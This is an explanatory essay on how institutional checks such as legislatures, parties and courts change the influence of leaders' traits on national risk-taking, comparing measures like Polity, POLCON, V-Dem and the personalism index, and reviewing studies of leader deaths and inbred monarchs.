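# Institutional constraints and the effect of leaders' traits on national risk-taking

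## How institutions can change the effect of a leader's traits

Heads of government differ in ability, experience and appetite for risk. Writers have long disagreed about whether these differences change what countries do. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2008) describes the two extremes. Thomas Carlyle and other believers in the "Great Man" view attributed major events to the actions of a few individuals, while Tolstoy and Marx attributed them to broad social and technological forces and gave leaders little or no role. The sociologist Max Weber took a position in between. He thought a leader could have substantial influence, but only where other institutions were weak. Researchers can test this idea by asking how far parliaments, parties, courts and officials determine whether a leader's personal qualities affect national policy.

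A government engages in national risk-taking when it chooses a policy whose possible results vary widely and include severe losses for the country. Starting a war is the standard example, and forcing peasants into collective farms is another. Such a risk may or may not be worth taking.

A leader trait is a lasting feature of a leader, such as ability, experience, age or attitude to risk, that exists before the decision a researcher wants to explain. If a president turns cautious because a war is going badly, that caution cannot explain why the war began. In *Why Leaders Fight*, Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015) therefore trace leaders' tolerance for risk to their lives before office, using data on more than twenty attributes of world leaders from 1875 to 2004. A leader effect is the difference between a national outcome under one leader and what it would have been under another, and only one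 of these outcomes can be observed.

An executive constraint is any institution or group that can block, delay or alter a head of government's decision, or punish the leader for it. A written constitution can be a constraint, and so can a coalition partner or a group of generals. The term is broader than the political scientist George Tsebelis's "veto player", an actor whose agreement a government needs to change policy. If constraints change how strongly a leader's trait affects an outcome, statisticians call them a moderator.

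### Greenstein's two questions

The statement that a leader "made the difference" combines two claims, which the political scientist Fred Greenstein separated in *Personality and Politics* (1969). The first is that the outcome depended on what the leader did, which Greenstein treated as a question of action dispensability. The second is that someone else in the same post would have acted differently, which is a question of actor dispensability. A leader effect exists only if both claims are true.

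Greenstein (1967) pointed out in *The Impact of Personality on Politics* that, strictly speaking, the actor's personal characteristics are dispensable rather than the actor, since somebody has to hold the post. Greenstein's quick test is to imagine how the other available candidates would have performed in the same circumstances. A prime minister should therefore be compared with the few colleagues who might have had the job, not with a random citizen.

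Mukunda (2011), in *The paths of glory*, a doctoral thesis on when leaders matter, judges that the alternative prime ministers would have made decisions very similar to Neville Chamberlain's on appeasing Germany. If so, the decisions may have mattered a great deal to Europe even though Chamberlain's own character explains little about them. This judgment rests on a counterfactual, as does any judgment about how much an individual leader's character mattered.

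### Average, slope and spread

The claim that institutions restrain leaders can mean three things, each of which can be true while the others are false. Constrained governments may take fewer risks on average, whoever is in charge. Constraints may weaken the link between a leader's trait and the outcome, so that it matters less whether a bold or a cautious person holds office; on a graph of risk-taking against the trait, the slope would be flatter. Or constraints may narrow the range of national outcomes, preventing great successes as well as disasters.

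A small model with invented numbers makes the slope claim exact. Let the probability that a government takes a gamble in a given year be

P = 0.10 + 0.08T − 0.06CT

Here T is the leader's appetite for risk, in standard deviations above or below the average of the people who might lead, and C is the strength of constraint, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The term in which C multiplies T is the interaction. Collecting the terms in T gives a slope of 0.08 − 0.06C, so one extra standard deviation of risk appetite adds 8 percentage points to the probability with no constraint and 2 points with full constraint.

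| Leader | No constraint (C = 0) | Half (C = 0.5) | Full (C = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (T = −1) | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Average (T = 0) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Bold (T = +1) | 18% | 15% | 12% |

When leaders face no institutional constraint, a straight line gives impossible negative probabilities for those more than 1.25 standard deviations below the average, so researchers usually fit a curve.

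The middle row does not change. In this model, constraints do not change the average amount of risk that governments take. They pull every leader towards the middle, so the cautious leader gambles more often, as might happen if a belligerent cabinet pushed a timid prime minister into a war.

A pure veto works differently because it can only stop gambles. Suppose a legislature blocks half of all gambles, no matter who proposes them. The three probabilities without constraint fall from 2, 10 and 18 percent to 1, 5 and 9 percent. This halves both the average and the gap between the bold leader and the cautious one, which shrinks from 16 percentage points to 8, but the bold leader is still nine times as likely to gamble. A researcher who measures the trait's effect in percentage points will therefore report that the legislature weakened it, while one who uses ratios will report that it did not.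 Suppose instead that a treaty makes war slightly less attractive to every leader and lowers each probability by one percentage point. The average then falls, but the gap in percentage points stays the same.

*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) makes the classic argument about the spread of outcomes by comparing a country to an investment fund. The fund's managers differ in ability, act independently, and are hard to rank before they start work. The expected return is the same whether one manager runs the whole fund or ten managers run a tenth each. With ten, however, the standard deviation of the return is only about a third as large, because the other managers' results dilute the effect of any one person's talent or incompetence. Similarly, a centralised state may get a Lee Kuan Yew or an Idi Amin, to use Sah's examples. Sah argues only that concentrated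 authority makes performance more volatile, not that real dictatorships and democracies perform equally well on average.

Choosing a few rulers carefully reduces this volatility only to a limited extent. Sah observes that candidates learn to pass whatever test a state sets, and that nobody can fully foresee which qualities a country will need, so a larger and more varied group of decision-makers is a form of insurance.

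Institutions that compress the effect of leaders' traits can also block good proposals, as Sah shows for committees. Suppose a committee has three members, each of whom approves 80 percent of good proposals and 20 percent of bad ones (these figures are again invented). If a proposal needs two votes, the committee approves about 90 percent of the good proposals and 10 percent of the bad. If it needs all three, the committee approves less than 1 percent of the bad proposals, but only 51 percent of the good ones. Which rule is better depends on the quality of the proposals. If approving all of them would break even, and members are as likely to reject a good one as to accept a bad one, Sah finds that a simple majority is best. If approving all of them would lose on balance, the best rule is stricter. This suggests requiring broader agreement for wars of choice, if their losses tend to outweigh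 their gains, than for economic reform in a stagnating country.

Dividing authority does not always add hurdles. Sah contrasts an organisation in which two managers must approve a project in turn with one in which either manager can launch a project alone. The second arrangement lets through more projects of every kind. By the same logic, a state may take more gambles if its president and its army command can each start an operation alone.

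Data on economic growth fit the claim about spread reasonably well. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, tested Sah's conjecture and found that growth varied more in more centralised societies, both between countries and within them. The best and worst performers were both more likely to be autocracies. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, used records from more than 180 countries, some dating back to 1789. Across decades, the standard deviation of average annual growth was 3.2 percentage points in autocracies and 2.1 in democracies. In the worst 5 percent of decades for each regime type, the economy shrank by at least 2.7 percent a year in autocracies and at least 0.5 percent in democracies.

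In these raw figures, growth varied less in democracies than in autocracies and was also higher on average, at 2.4 percent a year against 1.0 percent. But the result on volatility weakens when Knutsen compares each country only with itself at other times. In that comparison, it is no longer statistically significant if countries are simply classed as democracies or autocracies. Some of the extra volatility in autocracies probably comes from other features of the countries that tend to be autocratic. Growth also swings for reasons unrelated to who governs, so a wide spread in growth rates is weak evidence about leaders.

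### Restraint and screening

Institutions can weaken the influence of leaders' traits by restraining what leaders can do in office and by screening which kinds of people become leader. Mukunda's thesis combines both in Leader Filtration Theory. In the first stage, parties and long political careers filter the candidates until those who remain are much alike, so it makes little difference which of them wins. Some leaders bypass this process and take office "unfiltered". In the second stage, the leader faces constraints from inside and outside the organisation, and an unfiltered leader can have a very large impact if these constraints are weak.

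In the model, the reductions from restraint and screening multiply. The variance in gambling due to differences between leaders equals the square of the slope times the variance of T. With no constraint, the slope is 8 points and the variance of T is 1, so the variance due to leaders is 64. Full constraint cuts the slope to 2 points, which reduces the variance due to leaders 16-fold, to 4. If institutions also screen candidates so that the standard deviation of T among actual leaders is halved, the variance of T falls to a quarter. The variance due to leaders then falls another 4-fold, to 1, for a total reduction of 64-fold.

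Screening can also shift the average. If party selectors prefer cautious people and the typical leader has a T of −0.5, the typical probability of a gamble is 6 percent instead of 10, even in a country where nobody can block a sitting leader's decisions.

A researcher who sees only outcomes cannot tell the two channels apart. The algebra in Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, makes the reason plain. They compared economic growth before and after a leader's death from natural causes or an accident, and asked whether growth changed more than chance would allow. In their model the part of the change due to leaders has a variance of

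2θ²σ²(1 − ρ)

where θ is the effect of leader quality on growth, σ² is the variance of quality among leaders, and ρ is the correlation between one leader and the next. Restraint lowers θ. Screening lowers σ² or raises ρ. Growth figures reveal only the product. A 16-fold fall could mean that leaders have a quarter of their former effect, or that the standard deviation of their quality is a quarter of what it was, or that ρ has risen from 0 to about 0.94. To put a size on θ at all, Jones and Olken had to set σ to 1 and ρ to 0, and they warn that their test can find nothing where successive leaders are alike, even if leaders do affect growth. Their finding that growth shifted after the deaths of autocrats but not of democratic leaders is therefore compatible with strong restraint in democracies, with thorough screening, or with both.

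To separate the channels, a researcher has to measure the trait itself or find a setting in which one channel is closed. Screening was largely absent in Europe's hereditary monarchies, because the crown passed to the heir regardless of ability. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) studied 339 monarchs in 13 states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. They took a historian's ratings of the monarchs' cognitive ability and used the degree of inbreeding in each monarch's ancestry as a source of nearly random variation in ability. They found that ability strongly affected how states fared when monarchs had few limits on their power, but made almost no difference when parliaments checked them. Since nobody had selected these rulers for talent, the difference suggests that parliaments worked by restraining them. However, parliaments did not arise at random, so the constrained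 states may have differed in other ways, and the results for ability may not apply to appetite for risk.

American presidents have all held the same office, so restraint varies less among them than it does between countries, but their routes to power differ widely. Mukunda predicted that unfiltered presidents would appear disproportionately among both the best and the worst in historians' rankings, and the rankings strongly supported this. But the rankings measure reputation, and historians may give extreme marks to any president who governed in dramatic times.

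### When a check filters a preference

The single number C omits much of what determines whether a check works. A check filters out a leader's preference only if the person who holds the check wants something different from the leader, learns of the plan in time, and can act on that knowledge.

A legislature restrains a leader only when the two disagree. Even one with full power over war and peace will not stop a war that its majority also wants. The Chamberlain case shows the check working only where he and the potential alternative prime ministers disagreed. Mukunda concludes that British policy then followed their preferences rather than his. If a party screens its leader and its legislators by the same standards, the legislators will seldom object to the leader's decisions.

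How early a leader consults ministers depends on the need for speed and secrecy. Consultation takes time and, as Sah notes, the delay probably does more harm the faster circumstances change. A leader in a crisis therefore has a legitimate reason to skip consultation, but can also use urgency as an excuse. Information also becomes less accurate as it passes from one person to another, so a minister may hear of a plan early enough and still misjudge it.

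In a personalist regime, other people lose the power to act against the leader. One person controls appointments, the security forces and policy, and no organised group can punish that person. Generals may know of a reckless plan and detest it, but still have no safe way to oppose it.

A check that looks complete on paper can be weak in practice because all three conditions must hold at once. If each holds 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three hold together only 34 percent of the time. In the model, a constitution with a nominal C of 1 then behaves like one with a C of 0.34, and a one-standard-deviation increase in a leader's risk appetite raises the probability of a gamble by about 6 percentage points, rather than the 2 that the formal rules would suggest. Assuming independence probably overstates the strength of the check, since a leader who expects resistance has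 the most reason to hide the plan.

Institutions can constrain a leader even if they can only punish the leader after the event. A legislature that learns of a secret operation a year later can still remove the leader, and a leader who foresees this may never order the operation. Researchers who count vetoes would miss this deterrence, because a legislature that leaders are afraid to provoke and one that never objects to anything may both have no vetoes on record.

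## How executive constraints are measured

Researchers cannot directly observe executive constraints, C in the model above, so they estimate them from constitutions, seat counts or expert judgment. The resulting indices often disagree, partly because they measure different powers. Some record who could block a leader's decision, while others record who could investigate it or remove the leader.

### Polity's seven-point scale

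The Center for Systemic Peace's *Polity Project* rates national governments on six components, which cover how executives reach office, what limits their authority and how open political competition is. Studies of leaders mostly use the executive-constraints component, which runs from 1 to 7.

Coders look for "accountability groups" that place regular limits on the chief executive. In Western democracies these are usually legislatures, but a ruling party, a council of nobles, a strong judiciary or the army in a coup-prone country can also qualify, so a dictatorship can score above the minimum of 1. The *POLCON_2005 Codebook* (Henisz, 2005) reprints the coding rules. A ruler who repeatedly governs by decree, ignores the constitution or dismisses the assembly at will scores 1. A score of 3 means slight to moderate limits, such as a legislature that can delay decrees. A score of 5 means that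 a legislature or party council often changes or defeats the executive's proposals. A score of 7 means that accountability groups have at least as much authority as the executive in most areas, or that they choose the executive and can withdraw their support, as in most parliamentary systems. Even scores are intermediate categories.

The rules exclude irregular limits, such as the threat of a coup or an assassination, so a dictator who holds back for fear of the generals may still score 1. But the same rules accept the military as an accountability group in some countries, and coders can find it hard to distinguish that role from the threat of a coup.

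The "chief executive" can also be a group. Where a cabinet or politburo governs collectively, the score describes the limits on that group, not on its individual members. The item may therefore miss the check on a prime minister whose colleagues can overrule a reckless plan. The annual series (data file *polity p5v2018*) ends in 2018.

### Tsebelis's veto players

Tsebelis, who developed veto player theory in a 1995 article and a 2002 book, begins by listing a country's veto players. These include those with a veto under the constitution, like a president or a second chamber, and the parties in a governing coalition. Policy change generally becomes harder as the number of veto players increases and their preferences move further apart.

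A veto player with the same preferences as another adds no further constraint. Suppose a country spends 2 percent of national income on its armed forces, and both the president and the legislature would ideally spend 3 percent. If each wants spending as close as possible to that ideal, each will accept any figure between 2 and 4 percent. The legislature's veto therefore blocks no change that the president would accept.

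The rule also applies to a player whose preferences lie between those of two others. Suppose one party wants 2.5 percent, a second wants 3 percent and a third wants 4 percent. Starting from 2 percent, the first party accepts increases up to 3 percent, the second up to 4 percent and the third up to 6 percent. Any increase that the first and third parties accept is also acceptable to the second, and the same is true of cuts from a high starting point. A coalition of three parties may therefore be no more constrained than a coalition of two.

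This is a method of analysis, not a yearly score for every country, so it has no end date. A researcher has to find out what each actor wanted on the issue. This is slow, but it shows whether the people who could block a leader disagreed with the plan.

### Henisz's political-constraint index

Witold Henisz, a management scholar at the Wharton School, turned a similar idea into a score from 0 to 1. He wanted to tell investors how easily a government could change the policies their returns depended on.

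The model behind the score represents policy as a point on a line from 0 to 1, and each actor wants policy to be as close as possible to its own preferred point. Henisz draws the preferred points and the existing policy at random, with every position equally likely. With n actors there are n + 1 random points, and the expected distance between neighbouring points is 1/(n + 2). An actor's discretion is the range of new policies that every actor with a veto would prefer to the existing one. The constraint score is 1 minus this discretion.

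When the executive is the only veto player, it can always move policy to its preferred point. Henisz therefore sets discretion at 1 and the constraint score at 0.

With two veto players, an executive and a legislature, the expected distance is 1/4. The three points sit at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and they can fall in six equally likely orders. In two of these the existing policy is in the middle. One actor wants to move left and the other right, so they can agree on nothing and the constraint score is 1. In the other four orders the existing policy is at one end. If it is at 1/4, the nearer actor, at 1/2, prefers anything between 1/4 and 3/4. The further actor, at 3/4, prefers anything above 1/4. They agree on a range of length 1/2, so the score is 1/2. The average over the six orders is

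(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 6 = 2/3

A second legislative chamber raises the score only to 4/5, because each new veto player adds less than the one before.

The score of zero for a lone executive is assumed rather than calculated by the method used for two actors. With one actor, the expected distance between the executive and the existing policy is 1/3, so the executive might be at 1/3 and the existing policy at 2/3. The executive would then prefer anything between 0 and 2/3 to the existing policy, and the two-actor method would give a constraint score of 1/3. A ruler with no legislature still ranks below one who faces a legislature, but the size of the gap depends on the assumption.

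Party alignment enters next. If the legislature always agreed with the executive, the two would act as one player and the score would fall from 2/3 to 0. Real legislatures lie somewhere in between, and Henisz places them with a measure of fragmentation, F, the probability that two members drawn at random belong to different parties. With one chamber, the score is

- (2/3) × F if the executive's party is the largest in the chamber or belongs to its ruling coalition
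- (2/3) × (1 − F) if the opposition controls the chamber

When F is 1/4, the score is 1/6 for a friendly chamber and 1/2 for a hostile one. The reasoning is that a leader can easily manage a large, united majority but has difficulty getting around a united opposition. When F is 3/4, the two scores swap, since a fractious coalition constrains a leader and a fractious opposition struggles to block anything.

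The formula is awkward for a chamber split evenly between two parties. F and 1 − F are both about 1/2, so the score is about the same whichever party is in control.

NBER's *Political Constraint Dataset (POLCON)* page reports that Henisz's scores correlate strongly with Polity's executive-constraints item. This correlation is weaker support for the scores than it seems, because they are partly based on that item. In the 2005 release, Henisz counts a legislature as effective only where the item is above 2, and he also uses it to help decide whether courts are independent.

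The 2005 release ends in 2004. Wharton's *The ESG Initiative presents an update to the POLCON dataset* announced data to the end of 2020, and Wharton's *The Political Constraint Index (POLCON) Dataset* lists a 2025 release that changes how Henisz constructs the veto points. The choice of release can matter. According to *Political Constraints III* in WeSIS, a database of social-policy indicators, the 2022 release added versions based on V-Dem data that differ from the older scores for a few countries.

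### V-Dem's expert ratings

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, has about 3,500 experts rate political institutions. Typically, five or more experts rate each indicator for a country, and V-Dem publishes a range of uncertainty with every estimate. The current data cover 1789 through 2025.

Its judicial index covers whether the executive respects the constitution and obeys court rulings, and whether judges can act independently, according to Our World in Data's *Judicial constraints on the executive index* (2026). The legislative index covers oversight, including whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice, whether other bodies would do so, and whether opposition parties can exercise oversight. None of these indicators measures veto power, so a parliament that holds thorough inquiries after every war but cannot prevent one could score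 well.

### The personalism index

Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz built an index in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018) to show whether one person dominates a dictatorship, which the measures above were not designed to do. Its eight indicators include whether the dictator personally controls the security services, chooses senior officials for loyalty, decides military promotions, and sets up loyal armed groups outside the regular army, and whether the ruling party's leadership simply approves the dictator's decisions. A statistical model combines the indicators into one score for each dictatorship in each year from 1946 to 2010. Jessica Weeks used earlier data of this kind, collected by Geddes, to sort autocracies into types.

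The index stops two years before Xi Jinping became leader of the Chinese Communist Party. It also omits democracies, so researchers cannot use it to test the recent claim that American foreign policy has become personalist. V-Dem's nearest equivalent, which Our World in Data's *Presidentialism index* (2026) describes as the concentration of power in one individual, includes democracies and runs to 2025. However, it measures that individual's freedom from legislatures, courts, electoral authorities and similar bodies, and leaves out the generals and party bosses who matter most in many dictatorships.

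### Four countries compared

The table below applies Henisz's 2005 formulas to the seats that parties won in the American and British elections of 2024 and the Russian election of 2021. It uses the veto points that Henisz recorded for 2004 (2001 for the American states) and treats China's legislature as a single bloc. Because this method is older, the scores may differ from those in the 2025 release. The last column gives each country's position on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which combines the two constraint indices with civil liberties and the quality of elections.

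| Country | Veto points besides the executive | Henisz, legislature only | Henisz, adding courts and states | V-Dem rank in 2025, of 179 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Two chambers, courts, states | 0.40 | 0.85 | 51 |
| Britain | One chamber, courts | 0.37 | 0.74 | 30 |
| Russia | One chamber | 0.31 | 0.31 | 162 |
| China | One chamber | 0 | 0 | 171 |

In the legislature-only version, Russia scores almost as high as Britain, even though the State Duma restrains Vladimir Putin much less than the House of Commons restrains a British prime minister. Once coders classify a legislature as effective, the formula uses only party labels, so Russia's tame opposition parties raise F as much as real ones would. If the coders had classified the Duma as ineffective, Russia would have scored 0.

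China's legislature also counted as effective in 2004, which means Polity's coders had given China at least a 3. Its score is 0 only because a single bloc holds all the seats.

The measures differ most for Britain. In July 2024 Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the Commons. Under Polity's rules such a government scores 7, the maximum, because the cabinet depends on Parliament's support. Tsebelis's method counts only one veto player, the same as in a one-party state, because Labour controls the Commons and the House of Lords can only delay most laws. Henisz's index gives 0.37 or 0.74, depending on whether the courts are counted.

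Much of this conflict comes from the difference between blocking a decision and removing a leader. The veto-based scores are low because a disciplined majority rarely defeats its own government. But the same majority can replace the prime minister, as when Conservative MPs forced out Boris Johnson in 2022, less than three years after he won a large majority. The maximum Polity score is less misleading than Tsebelis's count of one veto player if a prime minister fears that a failed gamble will end in removal, but Tsebelis's count is more accurate if the prime minister's own MPs like the gamble.

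### Formal rules and actual practice

The balance of power can shift while the constitution stays the same. Chaisty and Power (2021), in *Does Power Always Flow to the Executive?*, report that scholars disagree about how far the constitutional text determines that balance. Some argue that elections can change it in the short term.

How far constraints on the US executive fell in 2025 depends on the measure used. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) puts legislative constraints at 0.86 in 2024 and 0.61 in 2025, the lowest level in more than a century. Judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. The rating for whether Congress investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, on a scale of 0 to 4. Using a separate scale, the Century Foundation's *United States Democracy Meter 2025 Scoring* (2026) similarly lowered its rating of whether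 the executive stays within its constraints from 3 out of 4 to 1.

The legislature-only score from Henisz's formula stays at about 0.40 whether Congress is friendly or hostile to the president, because both chambers are almost evenly split between two parties. A researcher who used this score would conclude that constraints on the president had not changed.

Constraints on the executive in Britain have shifted more mildly while the rules stayed the same. Fox and Fowler (2022), in *Constitution and Governance in the UK*, argue that Brexit, the pandemic and the Johnson government's approach tended to marginalise Parliament. Under its rule for parliamentary systems, Polity would still have given Britain a 7 throughout.

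### General scores and security policy

All these indices rate a political system as a whole, but executives usually have more freedom in foreign and security policy than in taxation or welfare. They command the armed forces, control secret information and can act before others can object. The British government can legally send troops into combat without a vote in Parliament.

Henisz's index is the most exposed to this problem because its criteria concern public finance. He counts an upper chamber only if it has a substantive role in fiscal policy, and states or provinces only if they constrain national fiscal policy. American state governors cannot stop an airstrike, but the states help raise the country's score from 0.40 to 0.85.

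Polity's top category requires parity between the executive and other groups in "most areas of activity", so a country can score 7 even if war is the exception. Its coders also do not record a move to unlimited authority when a legislature grants emergency powers that the executive later gives up. A wartime government could therefore act almost without constraint for years and still not be coded at the bottom of the scale. V-Dem's indicator on investigations concerns unconstitutional, illegal or unethical conduct, so it may not cover the decision to fight a lawful but very ill-judged war.

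The error can be large. In the earlier model, one standard deviation of risk appetite raises the probability of a gamble by 8 − 6C percentage points. If a country's C is 0.9 in general but 0.3 in security policy, a researcher using the general score would expect an effect of 2.6 points, when the true effect would be 6.2.

General scores may still be useful for comparing countries. If constraint on security policy were half as strong as general constraint in every country, the countries would rank in the same order, and a study could still detect that constraints weaken the effect of leaders' traits. Comparisons become less reliable when this ratio varies, as it probably does between a president who commands a global military and a prime minister who needs coalition partners to stay in office.

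Some evidence links legislative scores to security policy. *American Backsliding?* (Williams, 2026) reports that constraints changed how strongly a leader's preference for military force affected the chance of starting an international conflict. Legislative oversight, rather than democracy itself, accounted for most of the result. This suggests using a specific measure of legislative constraint instead of a general democracy score, although a single set of results cannot settle which measure is best.

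### Coding constraint from behaviour

Expert ratings create a risk of circular reasoning. Suppose every country has identical institutions, and experts lower a country's constraint score whenever its leader starts a war without consulting anyone. All such wars will then appear in countries with low scores, and a researcher may conclude that weak constraints caused the wars, when in fact the wars caused the low scores.

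Leaders' behavior can affect some indicators of executive constraints. Polity's evidence for unlimited authority includes ignoring the constitution and repeatedly ruling by decree. V-Dem's scores describe the situation on 31 December, so the score for a given year may reflect a war that began in February. Using several experts reduces the influence of one person's quirks, but does not help if they all draw the same conclusion from the same headlines.

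Using the previous year's score fixes only the simplest version of the problem. If a bold leader disregards the courts in the first year in office and starts a war in the second, the previous year's low score is partly a result of the leader's own temperament, so it cannot serve as an independent moderator of that temperament's effect. A score from the year before the leader took office is safer, but experts may revise their view of earlier years with hindsight, and an old score misses any real weakening of the institutions since.

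Seat counts are less vulnerable because elections fix them before most decisions. This is an advantage of Henisz's approach, although the 2005 release relies on Polity's coders to judge first whether a legislature is effective.

### Choosing an index

Polity's item is a reasonable choice for long historical comparisons up to 2018 that include monarchies and one-party states, as long as the differences being studied are large. It cannot distinguish among the many parliamentary democracies that score 7. Henisz's index suits questions about how easily a government can change economic policy, especially the version that includes courts and states. The legislature-only version is more relevant to war, but it provides little information about party control in two-party systems.

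V-Dem's legislative index is the best of these measures for studying whether oversight restrains leaders of democracies, and the only one that can track a rapid recent change. Small changes in V-Dem scores warrant caution because the estimates are uncertain. The American liberal democracy score for 2025 is 0.57, with a 68 percent interval of 0.51 to 0.62, which leaves roughly a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside that range.

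Tsebelis's method suits a single decision, such as whether a coalition partner could have stopped a particular invasion, if there are records of what each party wanted. For dictatorships, the Geddes, Wright and Frantz index comes closest to measuring whether anyone could punish the leader, but its data end in 2010. For later years, *The Legislative Power-Sharing in Non-Democracies Dataset* (Hecht 2025) estimates how much influence legislatures have over policy and state resources, with data to 2023. The *Political Regimes of the World Dataset, v.3.0* (2025) continues to 2024 and has a category for personalist rule, but a category cannot show gradual change, such as one man slowly taking control of a party-based regime.

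## Leader effects on growth, policy and territory

Leader effects are hard to measure because countries do not pick their leaders at random. Voters and generals tend to remove leaders when the economy is doing badly. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimate that when growth is one percentage point lower, the chance of a change of leader that year rises by half a percentage point. In a simple comparison of growth under different leaders, some bad luck would therefore look like bad leadership. The best evidence comes from cases in which chance decided who ruled or when a ruler left, through fatal illnesses and accidents, inbreeding in royal families, and the success or failure of assassination attempts.

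### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken began with 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because a failing economy may provoke an assassination. That left 65 deaths from natural causes and 12 from accidents. Growth data existed for 62 of these, and they dropped five of those because another leader of the same country had died shortly before. The remaining 57 deaths include many heart attacks, several air crashes and the drowning of Harold Holt, an Australian prime minister, while skin-diving.

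For each death, they compared average annual growth in income per person in the five years before with the five years after. They excluded the year of the death, when turmoil might distort the figures, and adjusted for lasting differences between countries and for good and bad years in the world economy.

A change in growth after one leader's death is weak evidence that the leader mattered, because growth varies so much anyway. In these countries, its standard deviation from year to year was about 6 percentage points. A five-year average then has a standard deviation of 6/√5, or 2.7 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Average growth could easily rise or fall by 3 or 4 points after a leader's death even if leaders made no difference.

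Jones and Olken therefore squared each change, divided it by the variance they would expect from ordinary fluctuations, and averaged the results. This average, which they call J, would be about 1 if leaders did not matter, but it was 1.31. Squaring is essential because growth should fall when a good leader dies and rise when a bad one does. Without it, the rises and falls nearly cancelled out, and the average change was −0.1 points.

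The size of the leader effect follows from J. If successive leaders are independent draws and σ is the standard deviation of annual growth, then

θ² = (J − 1) × σ² / 5 = 0.31 × 36 / 5 ≈ 2.2

and θ is about 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 points to annual growth, which would make a country about 16 percent richer after ten years. If successive leaders tend to resemble each other, the true effect is larger.

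The evidence is good but not overwhelming. Chance alone would produce a J this large about 6 percent of the time. For Jones and Olken's rank test, which compares each change with changes in the same country at other times, the figure was about 2 percent. Both results were stronger among the 47 leaders who had held office for at least two years. As a check, Jones and Olken moved the dates of death back by five or six years and found nothing unusual. Slow growth did not predict the deaths either.

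### Parties, legislatures and inflation

Jones and Olken then divided the deaths by regime type, using each country's overall Polity score in the year before the leader died. Among 29 autocrats, J was 1.62, which implies that a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raises annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. Among 22 democrats, J was 1.00, the value expected if leaders had no effect.

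Comparisons among autocracies bear more directly on constraints. After the deaths of nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, growth changed by an amount that would occur by chance only about one time in a thousand. After the deaths of 15 autocrats in countries with parties, the changes were not statistically significant. Effects were also much stronger in autocracies without a legislature. Weber would have predicted this pattern, but nine deaths are very few, and a significant effect in one group but not in another does not establish that the groups differ.

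The economists also looked for signs of screening by comparing autocrats who had seized power with those chosen by a party, a predecessor or voters. Effects seemed somewhat stronger among those who had seized power, but with 13 deaths in each group, the result was inconclusive.

The finding of no effect in democracies is also not completely secure. When Jones and Olken used two other classifications of regimes, the rank test detected some changes in growth after democratic leaders died, but these disappeared when they started the post-death period a year or two later.

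Growth is a demanding test of a leader's influence, since a head of government may change many policies without affecting economic growth. Among the policies they examined, Jones and Olken found the clearest changes in inflation, which shifted by unusual amounts after autocrats died but not after democrats did. This may be because autocrats have more control over their central banks. The evidence was mixed for government spending and weak for trade. They found no unusual changes in armed conflict, but warned that wars are too rare to draw strong conclusions from their sample.

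### Inbred monarchs

A leader's death shows that one leader replaced another, but not what either was like. Ottinger and Voigtländer could also study the ability of European monarchs, because Frederick Adams Woods, an American lecturer in biology, had rated rulers' intellects in the early twentieth century from biographies and histories. Of the 339 monarchs, Woods considered 123 clearly capable, 128 clearly incapable and 88 neither.

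Historians may call a king clever because his kingdom flourished. Inbreeding offers a way around this problem. The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 percent for a child of first cousins and 25 percent for a child of siblings. Carlos II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece, had a coefficient of 25.4 percent because his ancestors had been marrying relatives for generations. He did not speak until he was four, and Woods called him an "imbecile". Carlos III, who inherited the same throne in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9 percent and was regarded as one of the most successful rulers of his time.

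Royal families did not know that inbreeding did harm, so they had no reason to avoid it. But they might have married relatives more often when their states were in trouble, which would link inbreeding to later failure even if inbreeding did not cause it. To guard against this, Ottinger and Voigtländer isolated the inbreeding that came from marriages before the parents' generation and found much the same results.

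They first used inbreeding to predict ability, and found that one standard deviation more inbreeding lowered a monarch's rating by about 0.3 standard deviations. They then estimated how a state's territory and urban population changed with predicted ability. Woods's admiration for successful kings cannot affect predicted ability, which depends only on the family tree. Across all the monarchs, a ruler who was one standard deviation more able expanded the state's territory by 16 percent and its urban population by 14 percent during the reign.

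They scored the limits on royal power with Polity's rules for executive constraints, described in the previous section. They used the average score from five to ten years before each reign, so that a ruler's own actions could not affect his score, and counted a ruler as constrained if this average was above 4 on the seven-point scale. For unconstrained rulers, a one-standard-deviation increase in ability was estimated to add about 14 percent to territory and 16 percent to urban population. For constrained rulers, both estimates were slightly negative and neither was distinguishable from zero.

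In England before 1600, a monarch's ability mattered about as much to the state's performance as it did in Spain and France. Ottinger and Voigtländer find no such relationship after 1600. They link the change to the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution, which strengthened Parliament. But 1600 is only a rough dividing line. Charles I dissolved Parliament in 1629 and ruled without it for eleven years, and England's constraint score fell from 5 to 1. The score recovered only after 1640, when a new Parliament passed a law requiring Parliament to meet regularly.

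The statistical evidence that constraints change the effect of a ruler's ability is weaker than the evidence that ability matters. Inbreeding has to predict both ability and the interaction, which is ability multiplied by the indicator for a constrained ruler. It predicts ability well, with a test statistic of 37, but the statistic for the interaction is only 5.3. Economists often want at least 10, because weak predictors can produce biased estimates and misleading margins of error. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore also related inbreeding directly to territory and population, without using the ability ratings. Inbreeding was again harmful only where rulers were unconstrained.

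This addresses the weak predictor but not the small number of constrained monarchs. Ottinger and Voigtländer, in *Supplement to History's Masters*, classify only about 5 percent of reigns as constrained, or roughly 16 out of 332. If the share is the same among the 206 reigns in the main test, the result depends on about ten constrained rulers. In a simple comparison that covers more reigns and does not use inbreeding, constraints weakened the link between ability and territory but not between ability and urban population.

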